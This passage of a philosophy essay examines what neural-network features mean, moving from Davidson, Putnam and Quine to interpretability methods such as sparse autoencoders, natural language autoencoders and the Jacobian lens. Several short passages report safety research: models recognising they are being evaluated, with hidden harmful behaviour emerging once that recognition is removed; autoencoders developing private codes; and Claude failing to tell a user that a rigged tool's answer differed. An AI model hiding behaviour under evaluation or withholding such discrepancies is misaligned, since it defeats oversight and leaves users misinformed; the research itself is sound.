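Ludwig objects that two observers' responses have many causes in common. Two people watching the news on television might exclaim at the same moment. The screen, the broadcast signal, the studio and the distant event all caused both exclamations. Similarly, the cow's parents are a common cause of what the child and the teacher say. A second observer rules out causes that affect only one of the pair, but not shared causes farther back than the cow.

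Adding a second observer also doesn't determine which kind of cause gives a word its meaning. If the child and the teacher both say "cow" when they see certain horses in the dark, they share a response to "cow or horse in the dark", and comparing their reactions won't expose a mistake.

Davidson answered that people naturally class cows together and find each other's reactions to cows similar. Ludwig replies that this is a fact about human psychology, but Davidson's argument was supposed to show how thoughts get their content without assuming any psychology. It may also be false of other creatures. Some animals notice smells that we miss, and it is hard to predict what a very different creature would find similar. This second objection seems to me more serious for neural networks, which can class pictures by faint textures that no human notices.

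Verheggen's reading suggests a reply to the first complaint. She argues that Davidson never meant to explain meaning using only facts that don't involve it. On her account, only people who have already talked to each other about a world they share can have a language or thoughts. The circularity is then less damaging, because Davidson wasn't trying to avoid it. But the argument is also less useful for finding out whether a feature has any content, since it describes parties whose words and thoughts already have content.

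A different objection is that one person could distinguish being right from seeming right without anyone else. Ludwig imagines someone who sees what looks like a man on a hillside, walks closer, and finds a small withered tree. She has to give up her earlier belief, though nobody else was there to correct her. Her two views of the tree at different times seem to give her that distinction.

Davidson could reply that this takes too much for granted. The walker can correct herself only if both her thoughts were about a spot on the hillside, and the question was what makes them about that spot and not about the state of her eyes. But his own comparison with surveying counts against him a little. He says a person bolted to the ground couldn't tell how far away things are, whereas a person who can move can triangulate. The person who moves takes both measurements herself, and it isn't obvious why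 a creature that walks around a cow, seeing it from several sides, couldn't do something similar.

Ellis, in *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation*, questions the method behind the whole argument. Davidson asks what an interpreter needs to find out what someone thinks, and draws conclusions about what thinking requires. This works only if thoughts are by nature open to interpretation. Ellis finds little explicit defence of that assumption in Davidson's work, though he doesn't claim it is false. Without that assumption, triangulation is still a good way to gather evidence about meaning. If we couldn't find a cause we share with a network, we wouldn't know what its features meant, but they might still mean something.

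### "Turing's Test"

In 1950, Alan Turing proposed a test to replace the question of whether machines can think. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer, and tries to tell which is which. Davidson discusses the proposal in "Turing's Test", a 1990 essay reprinted in *Problems of Rationality* (2004). He simplifies it by leaving out the person, so the interrogator only has to decide whether the computer thinks.

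Davidson accepts that a long run of sensible answers in good English couldn't be an accident. Producing them must take somebody's knowledge of English and of the world, but that knowledge might be the programmer's. The interrogator can't tell whose it is, because typed messages don't show how the machine's words are connected to things. Davidson therefore objects that the test shows the interrogator too little of what is outside the machine, whereas earlier critics had objected that Turing looked only at outward behaviour.

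His first remedy is to bring the machine into the open, where the interrogator can watch it respond to things they can both perceive. His second is to ask about its past. He borrows an example from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, in which someone has only ever met "cogs", animals that look exactly like dogs but aren't. When this person finally sees a dog, he says "That's a dog", as we would. He is disposed to say just what we say, but on this account his history alone makes him wrong, because it makes his word "dog" apply to cogs.

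Suppose a computer has a camera and a program that makes it print "That's a dog" in front of dogs, and it has never encountered a cog. Davidson sees no reason to think that it means anything by what it prints. He doesn't rule out thinking machines, and says that he wouldn't change his mind about a friend who turned out to be made of silicon. But such a machine would have to resemble a person in important ways and to have learned from dealing with things in the world.

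A chat with a language model trained only on text meets the conditions of Davidson's simplified test almost exactly. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, warn that better conversation may strengthen people's impression of a mind without justifying it. Davidson goes further, holding that no amount of typed conversation could justify that impression by itself.

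Applied to a user and a model, triangulation would suggest, awkwardly, that the model's states are about text. The user and the model do react to each other and to a common cause, but their nearest common cause is the text. If we allow more remote causes, as Ludwig's television example suggests we must, then the Earth is a common cause too. It affected the sailors and astronomers who wrote about it, and their writing affected the model's weights.

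### Three contents for "the Earth is flat"

If a feature in such a model is active on the sentence "the Earth is flat", it might stand for the string of words, for certain writers' habit of treating the Earth as flat and writing accordingly, or for something about the planet. The table shows what follows if the feature is equally active on the sentence in a flat-earth newsletter and in a textbook that quotes it as a myth.

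| Content of the feature | Activity on the newsletter | Activity on the textbook |
|---|---|---|
| the words "the Earth is flat" | correct | correct |
| this writer treats the Earth as flat | correct | error |
| the Earth is flat | error | error |

The two errors in the last row are errors only if the feature works like a belief. We can understand a sentence without believing it, and a feature might likewise register what the sentence claims about the planet without the model treating the claim as true. The feature's content would still concern the Earth, but its activity on both texts would be correct.

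Experiments can help with the first row. If the feature is also active on "our planet is a disc" and on the same claim in Spanish, it probably doesn't stand for a string. Choosing between the writers and the planet is harder, because people who write about the shape of the Earth mostly get it right. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether text alone could connect a feature, or even a word, with the planet.

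### The octopus

Bender and Koller argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that a system trained only on text can't learn meaning. They imagine two English speakers, A and B, alone on separate islands and able to talk only by telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is good at finding patterns. In time it learns to predict B's replies, then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

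Small talk goes well. When A describes a catapult for coconuts, the octopus can send back suitable praise. Then a bear attacks, and A asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. Bender and Koller think the octopus would be no help. It has never seen a stick or a bear, and it couldn't pick out the coconut from a row of objects.

Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between expressions and what people use them to communicate, which is usually about something outside language. They argue that a learner given only the expressions has no way to work out what people use them to communicate.

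The bear example is no longer the strongest part of the argument, since current language models usually give sensible replies to requests like A's. They do so partly because they learn from far more text than two people could send down a cable. But the argument doesn't depend on the octopus failing, because it could reply perfectly about sticks even if "stick" were only a pattern of pulses to it.

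Bender and Koller mainly ask whether a model understands language, so their conclusion applies first to its words. It extends naturally to features, since if text gives the model no route to coconuts, none of its features can stand for coconuts. The conclusion doesn't affect the first row of the table, and it allows a thin version of the second, in which a feature stands for a pattern in how certain texts continue. But a feature could not stand for a writer's *belief* about the Earth, because that already involves the Earth.

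### Words with a history

Putnam admitted he couldn't tell an elm from a beech. His word "elm" still referred to elms, because he had picked it up from a community in which some people could tell the difference. Mandelkern and Linzen apply this idea to language models in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024). They say that even if a model's inputs are only strings, those strings have a history that leads back to people who used them to talk about things. They argue that this may be enough for the model's words to refer.

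On this view, the octopus refers to coconuts when it sends the word "coconut", even though it can't recognise one, just as Putnam could refer to elms without being able to recognise one. The sentence "the Earth is flat" would be false if a language model produced it, but marks in that shape left on a beach by waves would be neither true nor false, since they have no such history.

One might object that a person who picks up a name also has to intend to use it as others do, and that a model may have no intentions. Similarly, Davidson says that an interrogator is right to find meaning in a machine's sentences, though the machine itself may mean nothing by them. This disagreement matters a good deal if we want to know whether the model made a mistake, but little if we only want to know whether a sentence is false.

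Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, apply the same tradition to systems that don't produce sentences. In their main example, a bank's neural network called SmartCredit takes about 100,000 numbers describing a customer, Lucie, and gives her a score of 550. Its designers trained it on millions of old cases that human assessors had scored. With other training data, the same program might have rated political affiliation instead. So "550" is plausibly about credit because of where the system's training came from. Cappelen and Dever think that existing theories of this kind are modelled too closely on human beings and need to be made more general to fit machines.

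Lucie then points to a neuron in the middle of the network, whose first output is 13,483, and asks what *that* number means. The bank says it means nothing by itself. She is not convinced, but inherited reference gives her little support, because the score of 550 takes over the role of a score that people already used, while nobody ever used the 13,483.

The same is true of most features. As with "arthritis", other people's use can determine what the model's word refers to without determining the content of the feature behind it. So inherited reference can make the sentence "the Earth is flat" false while all three rows of the table remain possible.

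### Grounding through training

Coelho Mollo and Millière deal with features directly in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023). The title adapts an older puzzle about computers that work with symbols. If you tried to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, each definition would only lead you to more symbols you didn't understand. Language models calculate with vectors, or lists of numbers, but we can still ask what connects those vectors with anything outside the model.

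"The Vector Grounding Problem" distinguishes five things that people have called grounding, including links to the senses and to other words. Referential grounding, the kind that matters here, makes a state about something in the world. The paper explains it using theories of function like Millikan's and Shea's.

Training on human preferences is their best candidate for the history of selection that these theories require. People rate a model's answers, and they tend to prefer true ones. A causal chain therefore runs from the planet to the raters' knowledge of it, then to their ratings, and then to the weights. If a feature survived because it helped the model say correct things about the shape of the Earth, its content could be about the Earth. Its belief-like activity on "the Earth is flat" would then be an error, even in the newsletter.

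Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue that a camera or a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for this kind of grounding. They disagree here with Davidson, who wanted to see the machine among the things it talks about. They have a point, because a model could receive images without any of its states having the function of representing what the images show.

The raters are the weak link in the chain. Suppose they judge 1,000 answers and have false beliefs about 50 of the questions. A feature that tracked the facts perfectly would lead the model to give 50 answers that they marked down. A feature that tracked the raters' beliefs would lead to approval every time, so training would favour that feature if it favoured either. The raters' other 950 beliefs are true because of how the world is, so a feature that tracked their beliefs would also carry information about the world. But we would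 still have to choose which cause in the chain the feature stands for, the near one (the raters' beliefs) or the far one (the world).

### Meaning without reference

All of these views rely on a connection between the model and the world. Piantadosi and Hill argue in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022) that much of meaning doesn't need one. They favour a conceptual-role view, on which a state gets its meaning from its relations to other states. "Checkmate", for example, names no object, and to grasp it you need to know how it relates to kings, attacks, legal moves and winning.

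Of the views considered here, this one suits interpretability best. It covers internal features as well as words, and Piantadosi and Hill say that only an examination of a model's internal states could show what the model means. Researchers can trace how a "flat Earth" feature affects features for horizons, maps and voyages without having to find a planet that it refers to.

On a pure conceptual-role view, a feature's activity can be mistaken only if it conflicts with the model's other features, which is an unusual account of error. Suppose most of a model's features lead it to output that ships disappear hull first, that the Earth casts a round shadow on the Moon, and that a traveller who keeps going west comes home from the east. A feature that made the model treat the Earth as flat would conflict with all of this, so we could call its activity a mistake. But if another model were trained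 only on flat-earth newsletters and its features were fully consistent with each other, the view would give us no grounds for calling it wrong. Most of us would say that it is wrong because the Earth is not flat. To agree, a defender of the view would have to bring reference back in, at least for words such as "Earth".

### Twin Earth

Putnam's best-known example, from 1975, shows how much a purely internal account of meaning leaves out. Twin Earth is just like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers and taps has a very complicated formula, which Putnam shortens to XYZ, instead of H₂O. The two liquids look and taste the same, and in 1750 nobody on either planet could tell them apart. A man on Earth at that date has an exact double on Twin Earth (Putnam ignores the water in human bodies). The man uses "water" to refer to H₂O and his double uses it to refer to XYZ, although nothing in their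 heads explains the difference.

With networks, the thought experiment doesn't need to include bodies. If the libraries of the two planets in 1750 contained exactly the same strings, and someone trained a language model on each library from the same starting weights and with the texts in the same order, the two models would be identical. Each would have a "water" feature in the same place, with the same activity on every input and the same effect on every output. A probe, an automatic label or an intervention would therefore give the same result for both.

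Now a traveller brings a flask of XYZ to Earth and types to each model, "I have a flask of this clear, tasteless liquid." The "water" feature becomes active in both. If its content depends on where the texts came from, only the model trained on Earth's library has made a mistake. Nobody could discover this from the weights alone, because they would also have to know which planet the library was on.

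In this case, a pure conceptual-role view gives the two features the same content because their roles are the same. The view that the features stand for strings also gives them the same content. If reference is inherited, the two models' *words* refer to different things, but whether the features differ in content remains undecided. An account based on selection gives the features different contents, provided that training on text gave them the job of carrying information about a liquid.

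Davidson agreed with Putnam that what usually causes people to use a word helps to fix its meaning, but he saw no reason why the relevant similarity had to be chemical structure. If the speakers on both planets classify liquids by how they look and taste and how they quench thirst, "water" might apply to both H₂O and XYZ, in which case neither model is wrong about the flask.

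## What interpreters use where no environment is shared

Nobody can hold a flask of water in front of a text-only language model and watch how it reacts. If Davidson is right about triangulation, this leaves the interpreter without the common cause that would fix what the model's states are about. Researchers label the model's features anyway, using substitutes for a shared environment. Each substitute rules out some wrong labels but can't rule out others.

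### Labelled datasets

Interpreters most often use a dataset in place of a shared environment. People tag a collection of inputs, and researchers compare the tags with a feature's activity. The taggers have encountered horses, which the model has not, and their tags record what they think each sentence or picture is about.

How far this reaches beyond the input depends on where the tags come from. Someone who tags sentences as polite or rude relies only on the sentences, which the model also receives. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) instead uses a dataset of English essays tagged with the writer's native language, which is one of nine. The writer's native language doesn't depend on how the essay reads, so the tag can be evidence against a feature even when any reader would have made the same guess.

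Even with a tag like this, several labels for a feature remain possible. Suppose a feature is active on 80 of 100 essays by speakers of one language and on 15 essays by other people. Suppose also that these 95 essays are the only ones that leave out articles such as "the". The label "speaker of that language" then has 20 misses and 15 false alarms, while "leaves out articles" has none. But people would notice this only if someone had also tagged the essays for missing articles.

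A dataset, like a probe, can't reveal a category that nobody thought to define. It also can't expose a mistake that the taggers share with the network, such as counting mules as horses.

### Several languages, and pictures

In 2024, researchers at Anthropic described a feature in one of their Claude models that was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. It was also active on texts about the bridge in other languages and on pictures of it. This other activity would be a mistake if the feature stood for the English words "Golden Gate Bridge", but it is correct if the feature stands for the bridge.

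The pixels in a photograph of a bridge have almost nothing in common with the tokens of a Chinese sentence about it, except that the bridge helped to cause both. This is a little like Davidson's example of two people looking at the same cow, but here the photograph and the sentence are both inputs to one network.

Newer models give similar results. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a technique that lists words a model is disposed to say. It showed the model recognising an image of a face, and recognising a protein's biological function from its raw sequence. These single examples are weaker evidence than a feature tested on many inputs, but they too count against reading the model's states as mere strings.

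Agreement across channels has two weaknesses. The channels have more in common than the bridge. People took the photographs, wrote the captions and named the bridge, so "what people call the Golden Gate Bridge" would fit as well. The channels can also share an error. Lisbon has a very similar red suspension bridge. If tourists often posted pictures of it under the wrong name, the feature might be active both on the Lisbon photographs and on descriptions of the view from Lisbon. The two channels would agree, but we would still have to decide whether the network had confused two bridges or had one category for both.

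### Changing the input and the output

The Golden Gate feature also affected what Claude wrote. When the researchers raised the feature's activity far enough, Claude answered a question about its physical form by saying it was the bridge. An interpreter can therefore test a label against both what activates the feature and how the feature changes the output.

Protein language models, for example, learn from strings of letters that each stand for an amino acid, one of the building blocks of proteins. They are usually trained to fill in a hidden letter. Such a model has no contact with proteins themselves, just as a text-only model has no contact with water.

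Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, trained sparse autoencoders on ESM-2, a protein language model, and found several features that were active on the amino acid glycine, written G. Three were active where a G occurs at every third position, as in collagen, and three others were active on glycine in general. An interpreter who had seen only collagen might have labelled all six "glycine".

Simon and Zou compared the effects of the two groups of features by giving the model a short sequence with a G in it and a hidden letter three places later. They raised the features' activity on the G alone. The "every third position" features made another G more likely at the hidden position and had a weaker effect on further repeats. The general glycine features changed the prediction only at the original G. The two groups therefore differ in their effects as well as in what activates them, and "repeating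 glycine" is a better label for the first group than "glycine".

The experiment doesn't show whether these features stand for an amino acid or a letter. The model's inputs and outputs are both letters, so the description "a G at every third place in the string" predicts every result as well as a description in terms of amino acids.

A mistake can also affect both what activates a feature and what the feature does to the model's output. Suppose a language model has merged two physicists called John Smith. One feature is active on texts about either man, and raising it makes the model attribute both men's discoveries to a single person. The evidence from inputs and outputs agrees, so the interpreter needs a record that doesn't depend on the model to discover that there were two men.

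### Protein databases

Swiss-Prot is a database of what biologists know about proteins, often including which stretch of amino acids does a particular job. Simon and Zou used it to label features. They turned its annotations for 50,000 proteins into yes-or-no tags for each amino acid, covering 433 concepts. They then compared the tags with each feature's activity, using half the proteins to find matches and the other half to check them.

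Recall calculated by position is low for a feature that is active at only a few positions in a long region. One feature was active at just two positions in a tyrosine recombinase domain, a region hundreds of amino acids long. All of its activity in the test fell inside such domains, so its precision was perfect, but its recall was only 0.011. Simon and Zou therefore calculated recall by domain, counting a domain as found if the feature was active anywhere in it, which raised this feature's recall to 1. They counted a feature as matching a concept if the resulting F1 score was above 0.5 in both halves of the data.

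By this standard, up to 2,548 features in a layer matched a concept, compared with at most 46 neurons. The features covered up to 143 concepts and the neurons 15. When the researchers shuffled the model's weights, no features matched the biological concepts, though hundreds still matched single amino acids.

The standard is fairly lenient. A feature with a recall of 1 passes if its precision is above one third, so almost two thirds of its activity could fall outside the concept. This activity might be mistaken, or the network's category might be wider than the database's. Three features in one group received the label "TonB-dependent receptor beta barrel", a barrel-shaped structure found in certain proteins. One matched it almost perfectly, with a score of 0.998. The others scored 0.793 and 0.611 because they were also active on other kinds of beta barrel. Their activity there looks like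 an error only if we take the database's label as exact.

The database used to judge a feature can also be wrong. Another feature was active on a single amino acid in the Nudix box, a short pattern found in a family of enzymes. Every protein that strongly activated it had a Nudix annotation in Swiss-Prot, except one. Swiss-Prot was missing an annotation for that protein, so the exception was neither a mistake by the network nor evidence of a wider category. The region around the active position closely resembled the annotated Nudix boxes, and when Simon and Zou looked the protein up in InterPro, another database, they found a reference to a Nudix motif.

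This is good evidence, but InterPro confirms only that the motif is somewhere in the protein, not that it is at the position the feature picked out. InterPro also relies heavily on comparing sequences, so the same resemblance could cause errors in both InterPro and the model. A laboratory test of the protein would be a more independent check.

Simon and Zou describe a similar gap for another type of domain, and other databases again helped to confirm it. They also use a feature to suggest where certain enzymes bind other molecules, but say that these suggestions still need to be validated. An interpreter with unlimited charity would treat every mismatch as a gap in the database, and so would never find a mistake by the network.

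Swiss-Prot concepts label fewer than 20% of the features. Adams and colleagues (2025), in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, treat features that help with prediction but match no known function as hypotheses about mechanisms that biologists haven't discovered. Some are probably new biology and others quirks of the model, but we can't use a database to distinguish them until somebody has studied the proteins.

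### Asking the model for a description

Few subjects have a record as detailed as Swiss-Prot. Another approach is to have a language model put its own activity into words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, do this with two modified copies of the model they want to interpret. One copy, the verbalizer, receives the activations from a single point in a text and writes a description of them. The other, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to reproduce the activations. Training reduces the error

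‖h − R(z)‖²

where *h* is the original list of activations, *z* is the description and *R(z)* is the reconstruction. A score of 0 means that the reconstructor does no better than always guessing the average, and 1 means that it is always exactly right. The autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

This objective doesn't require the descriptions to be true, or even to be in English. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the reconstructions improved. The researchers prevented this by first training both copies on summaries written by another Claude model, and by penalising the verbalizer for drifting too far from its starting point.

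The yawl problem therefore arises here too. The verbalizer might use "yawl" for any two-masted boat, and the reconstructor, trained alongside it, might learn to interpret the word that way. The reconstructions would then be accurate even though the word would mislead an English reader.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by shuffling the points in the descriptions, paraphrasing them and translating them into French. None of these changes made the reconstructions much worse, so the reconstructor doesn't seem to rely on exact wording. But a shift in what a word means could survive translation. If the model's category for "yawl" is wider than ours, it may well apply the French word just as widely.

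*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found stronger signs of private codes in an artificial setting where the researchers knew which statements were true. When verbalizers and reconstructors were trained together, they consistently developed false wording that the reconstructions depended on.

In a milder case from real text, a description of a passage about Korean historical records claimed that the passage referred to the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, the annals of a Korean dynasty, which it never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting false claims related to the subject damaged the reconstructions more than deleting unrelated false claims. So the claim about the annals might be false, or it might be how this verbalizer conveys "Korean court history". *How robust are natural language autoencoders* similarly calls a description implausible, but not false, if it says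 that a baking recipe is about dogs, because the description might still correctly explain the model's computation.

A description can also identify a set of activations while giving little information about them, as a number plate identifies a car. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a result by Slava Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method. His descriptions picked out the right activations from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple probes classified the same activations better. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes the criticism stated in its title.

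Interventions provide some evidence that the words have their normal meanings. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but included a line of code that rewarded even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions of its activity at one token, reconstructed the activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model's activity. Odd answers became more common. Neither word appears in the answer, so the edit must have done more than make one word more likely. But the model's behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the result doesn't seem to be reproducible on the public version.

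In other cases, the researchers don't take the descriptions at face value. They gave the model a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model answered 491 without mentioning the tool's result. The descriptions referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had registered a discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive anyone.

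They had to make a similar judgement about the word "evaluation". They searched 50 ordinary coding conversations for signs that the model thought it was being tested, and flagged two. Both were about designing evaluations, so the word probably described the topic.

### Words the model is ready to say

Gurnee and colleagues don't train a second model to write descriptions. Instead, they calculate how activity in a given layer affects what the model is likely to say. For each layer, they estimate

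J = average of (change in final layer ÷ small change in this layer)

The Jacobian *J* is averaged over the current token, later tokens and 1,000 prompts. Multiplying a layer's activations by *J* and applying the model's usual output step gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and the highest-scoring tokens serve as the description. This method is called the Jacobian lens. Averaging over many prompts is meant to pick out what the model could say in a suitable context, even if it isn't about to say it. For example, when Claude was asked to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying an unrelated sentence, the lens showed "arithmetic", then "nine", then "seven" in successive layers.

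They tested the lens by swapping one word's direction for another's. When they asked Claude to think of a sport, the lens showed "Soccer". After they replaced the direction for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", Claude answered that it had been thinking of rugby. Across 14 categories, such swaps put the new word among the model's five most likely answers 88% of the time.

The researchers then split fuller representations of each concept into a part that the lens could express in words and a remainder. The part expressible in words made up only 6% to 7% of the variation, but swapping it succeeded 59% of the time. Swapping the remainder, which held most of the variation, succeeded only 5% of the time.

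The lens can also miss a property that the model is using. Claude continued a passage in the correct tense, but "past" appeared in the lens only when the researchers asked when the events took place. So we shouldn't conclude from the word's absence that the model has failed to recognise the tense. The basic lens is also limited to concepts that fit in a single token.

According to Anthropic, once "France" appears in the part of Claude's activity that the lens can read, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. This suggests that this activity does more than make the model more likely to output the word "France".

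Still, the lens labels a direction with the word that the direction promotes. If a model called ketches "yawls", the lens would label its representation of ketches "yawl". In some safety tests, the lens showed "fake" and "fictional", which Gurnee and colleagues interpret as signs that the model recognised it was being evaluated. But the same words would also fit a model that took the scenario for a story. Removing these representations sometimes brought out previously hidden harmful behaviour, which shows that they affect what the model does, but either interpretation could explain the effect.

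### Agreement between models

A second model might seem able to play the part of Davidson's second observer. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, rests on growing agreement between larger and better models. As Landau and Keren explain, researchers calculate how similar each model's activations are for every pair of inputs, and then compare the two sets of similarities. Here are some invented figures for two image models:

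| Pair of photographs | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| horse at noon, horse at dusk | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| horse at dusk, cow at night | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| cow at noon, cow at night | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The models agree very well, but both put the cow at night closer to a horse than to another cow. They may have made the same mistake, or they may share a category that we lack.

Much of the reported agreement between models disappeared when Gröger, Wen and Brbić corrected for chance in 2026, but Pierucci and colleagues note that models still tended to place the same inputs close together. Gröger and colleagues call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. The hypothesis doesn't help much with our cow example, because placing the cow next to a horse is the kind of local agreement that remained after the correction.

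Comparing models is better at exposing accidents of one model's training than errors the models share. Suppose each of two models gets 10% of a set of facts wrong. If their errors are independent, they will both be wrong on only 1% of the facts. But if they learned the same misconceptions from the same web pages, they could give the same wrong answers on the full 10%. Pierucci and colleagues add that two models could converge on the same distinction even if human terms couldn't adequately describe it. When models agree, we can be more confident that their shared category isn't a quirk of one network, but not that it is correct or matches a human concept.

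### Correction in both directions

When Davidson's child and teacher disagree about an animal in a field, either of them could be wrong, and both can go and look. Most of the substitutes for a shared environment allow correction in only one direction. A score based on a dataset counts every mismatch against the network or its label, never against the dataset's tags. Two models that disagree give us a reason to investigate, but neither can show that the other is wrong. A verbalizer and its reconstructor adjust to each other, but after the initial summaries no English speaker corrects their use of words.

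Outside records come closest to triangulation. Simon and Zou found an omission in Swiss-Prot through the Nudix feature, and they had a second database to consult. Swiss-Prot could instead have shown that the feature's label was wrong.

Natural language autoencoders helped researchers find a flaw in the training data of an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes replied in Russian to English prompts. The autoencoders' descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a Russian speaker long before it replied. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore suspected, and later found, training examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language. Inferring that an English prompt came from a Russian speaker would have been right for some of those examples, though it was wrong for the new users. The descriptions were useful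 because researchers could check them against the training data.

In both cases, people did all the correcting. Davidson requires the two parties to respond to each other, but ESM-2 didn't respond to the discovery about Swiss-Prot. A model that uses tools and talks to people could come closer to meeting this requirement. When the rigged tool returned 492, Claude kept its own answer of 491, which was right. But it never told the user that the two answers differed, so the user couldn't find out which was wrong.

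## Determinacy: whether one description of a feature must be right

Claude's answer of 491 was right and the rigged tool's 492 was wrong, because arithmetic settles what the sum is. It is less clear that anything settles whether a feature means "horse" or "horse or cow at night". Someone who says that the choice between these labels is open might mean one of three things:

- One label is right, but we don't know which.
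- One label is right, but no evidence could ever show us which.
- There is no fact about which label is right, so there is nothing to know.

Three situations are easy to confuse, because the interpreter has no answer in any of them. We don't know how many coins are in a closed jar, but we could open it and count. Julius Caesar had either an odd or an even number of hairs on his head when he crossed the Rubicon, but the evidence is gone for good. And if a man's hair is thinning, there may be no fact about whether he is bald yet, even if we count every hair.

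Researchers can record every weight and activation in a network, so its case is more like that of the man with thinning hair than like Caesar's. If they still can't choose between two labels for a feature, lost evidence is probably not the reason.

### Rabbits and rabbit parts

Charity rules out translating "gavagai" as "wolf", since the speaker would then be wrong every time. In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine considered a rival to "rabbit" that charity can't rule out, "undetached rabbit part", which means something like an ear or a leg still on the rabbit. Whenever a rabbit is in view, so is a rabbit part, so a speaker who meant either would say "gavagai" on the same occasions and be right equally often.

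We might point at a rabbit's ear, then at its leg, and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that. A "yes" seems to favour "rabbit", since the ear and the leg are different parts of one rabbit. But the question uses the speaker's expression for "the same as", which we also had to translate. If that expression means "belongs to the same animal as", someone talking about parts should say "yes" too. Quine thought that by adjusting other translations in this way, we could write two complete manuals that fit everything the speaker is disposed to say. He also thought that meaning could depend only on such dispositions, so he concluded that no fact makes one manual correct rather than the other.

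Many philosophers reject that restriction to behaviour, and we can look inside a network. But this may not settle which description is right, because we must also translate each internal state we consult. Suppose a photograph of two horses activates both the horse feature and a "two" feature. If the first meant "undetached horse part", the second would be wrong, because the photograph shows far more than two horse parts. But we could relabel the second feature "parts of two different animals", and then both features would be right about the photograph.

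Undetached horse parts are present wherever horses are, so no photograph could distinguish "horse" from "undetached horse part". "Horse" and "horse or cow at night" differ over every cow at night, and they remain rivals only because an interpreter who prefers "horse" can call the feature's response to such a cow a mistake. Quine's example alone therefore doesn't show that there is no right answer about the cow, which would also require Kripke's point that a system's dispositions don't determine which of its responses are correct.

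### Natural properties

Lewis answered puzzles of this kind in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983). He held that some properties are more natural than others, meaning that things that share them really are alike. The philosopher Nelson Goodman's invented colour "grue" is an example of an unnatural property. A thing is grue if it is green and examined before a certain date, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue, so our use of the word "green" up to then fits either property.

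Lewis proposed that meaning depends both on how well a candidate fits our use of a word and on how natural the candidate is. "Green" therefore means green rather than a less natural property that fits our use equally well. He gave Kripke's sceptic the same answer, that addition is a better candidate than quus because quus doesn't carry on in the same way when the numbers get large. For Lewis, the most natural properties are those of fundamental physics, such as mass and charge. The longer the definition another property would need in those terms, the less natural it is.

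On this proposal, "horse" is a better description of the feature than "horse or cow at night" because it is a more natural category. Naturalness works like a penalty for the word "or", but the researcher doesn't set it, and it would remain even if English acquired a short word for the wider category.

The proposal does less well with "horse-shaped outline". An outline is probably much easier to define, using only geometry, than a species of animal. If we apply Lewis's measure literally, the feature is therefore more likely to mean the outline than the horse. We could count biological kinds as natural in their own right, but then we would need another way to compare the naturalness of a species with that of a shape.

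We can test the appeal to naturalness on Othello-GPT, where we have good evidence about which label is right. The better label, "mine", resembles "grue", because it covers black discs on Black's turns and white discs on White's. If researchers had only seen positions with Black to move, both labels would have fit, and naturalness would have favoured the wrong one, "black". A defender of Lewis could reply that naturalness only breaks ties, and that positions with White to move remove this tie. That's true, but the more natural label can still be a poor guess about a network.

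Goodman pointed out that someone who grew up with "grue" would need to mention a date to define "green". Likewise, a system that starts from "mine" has to mention whose turn it is to define "black". We could measure naturalness from the network's side, for example by counting a property as natural if a single direction picks it out. "Mine" would then count as more natural than "black". But if a single direction picked out cows at night as well as horses, that category would also be natural for the network, and we couldn't use naturalness to argue that its response to a cow at night was a mistake.

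### Counting the explanations of a small network

Quine's two manuals were imaginary, but in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted actual rival descriptions of networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, had learned XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The paper considers two algorithms for computing XOR. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1. The other checks whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is.

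| Inputs | Not both | At least one | Only the first | Only the second | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The algorithms always give the same answer, but their intermediate steps differ, so they would lead an interpreter to label the network's neurons differently.

The researchers started from the network and looked for circuits, which are subsets of its neurons and connections that compute XOR perfectly on their own. They found 85, and each circuit's neurons could be read as logical steps in about 536 consistent ways on average. The researchers also started from the two algorithms, looked for groups of neurons that matched the steps, and tested each match by intervening on the neurons. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

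In further experiments, the median number of explanations rose as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, from 38 to 910,000 by the first method and from 8 to 3,700 by the second. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match, and none had exactly one circuit reading. Preferring the simplest explanation didn't narrow them to one either.

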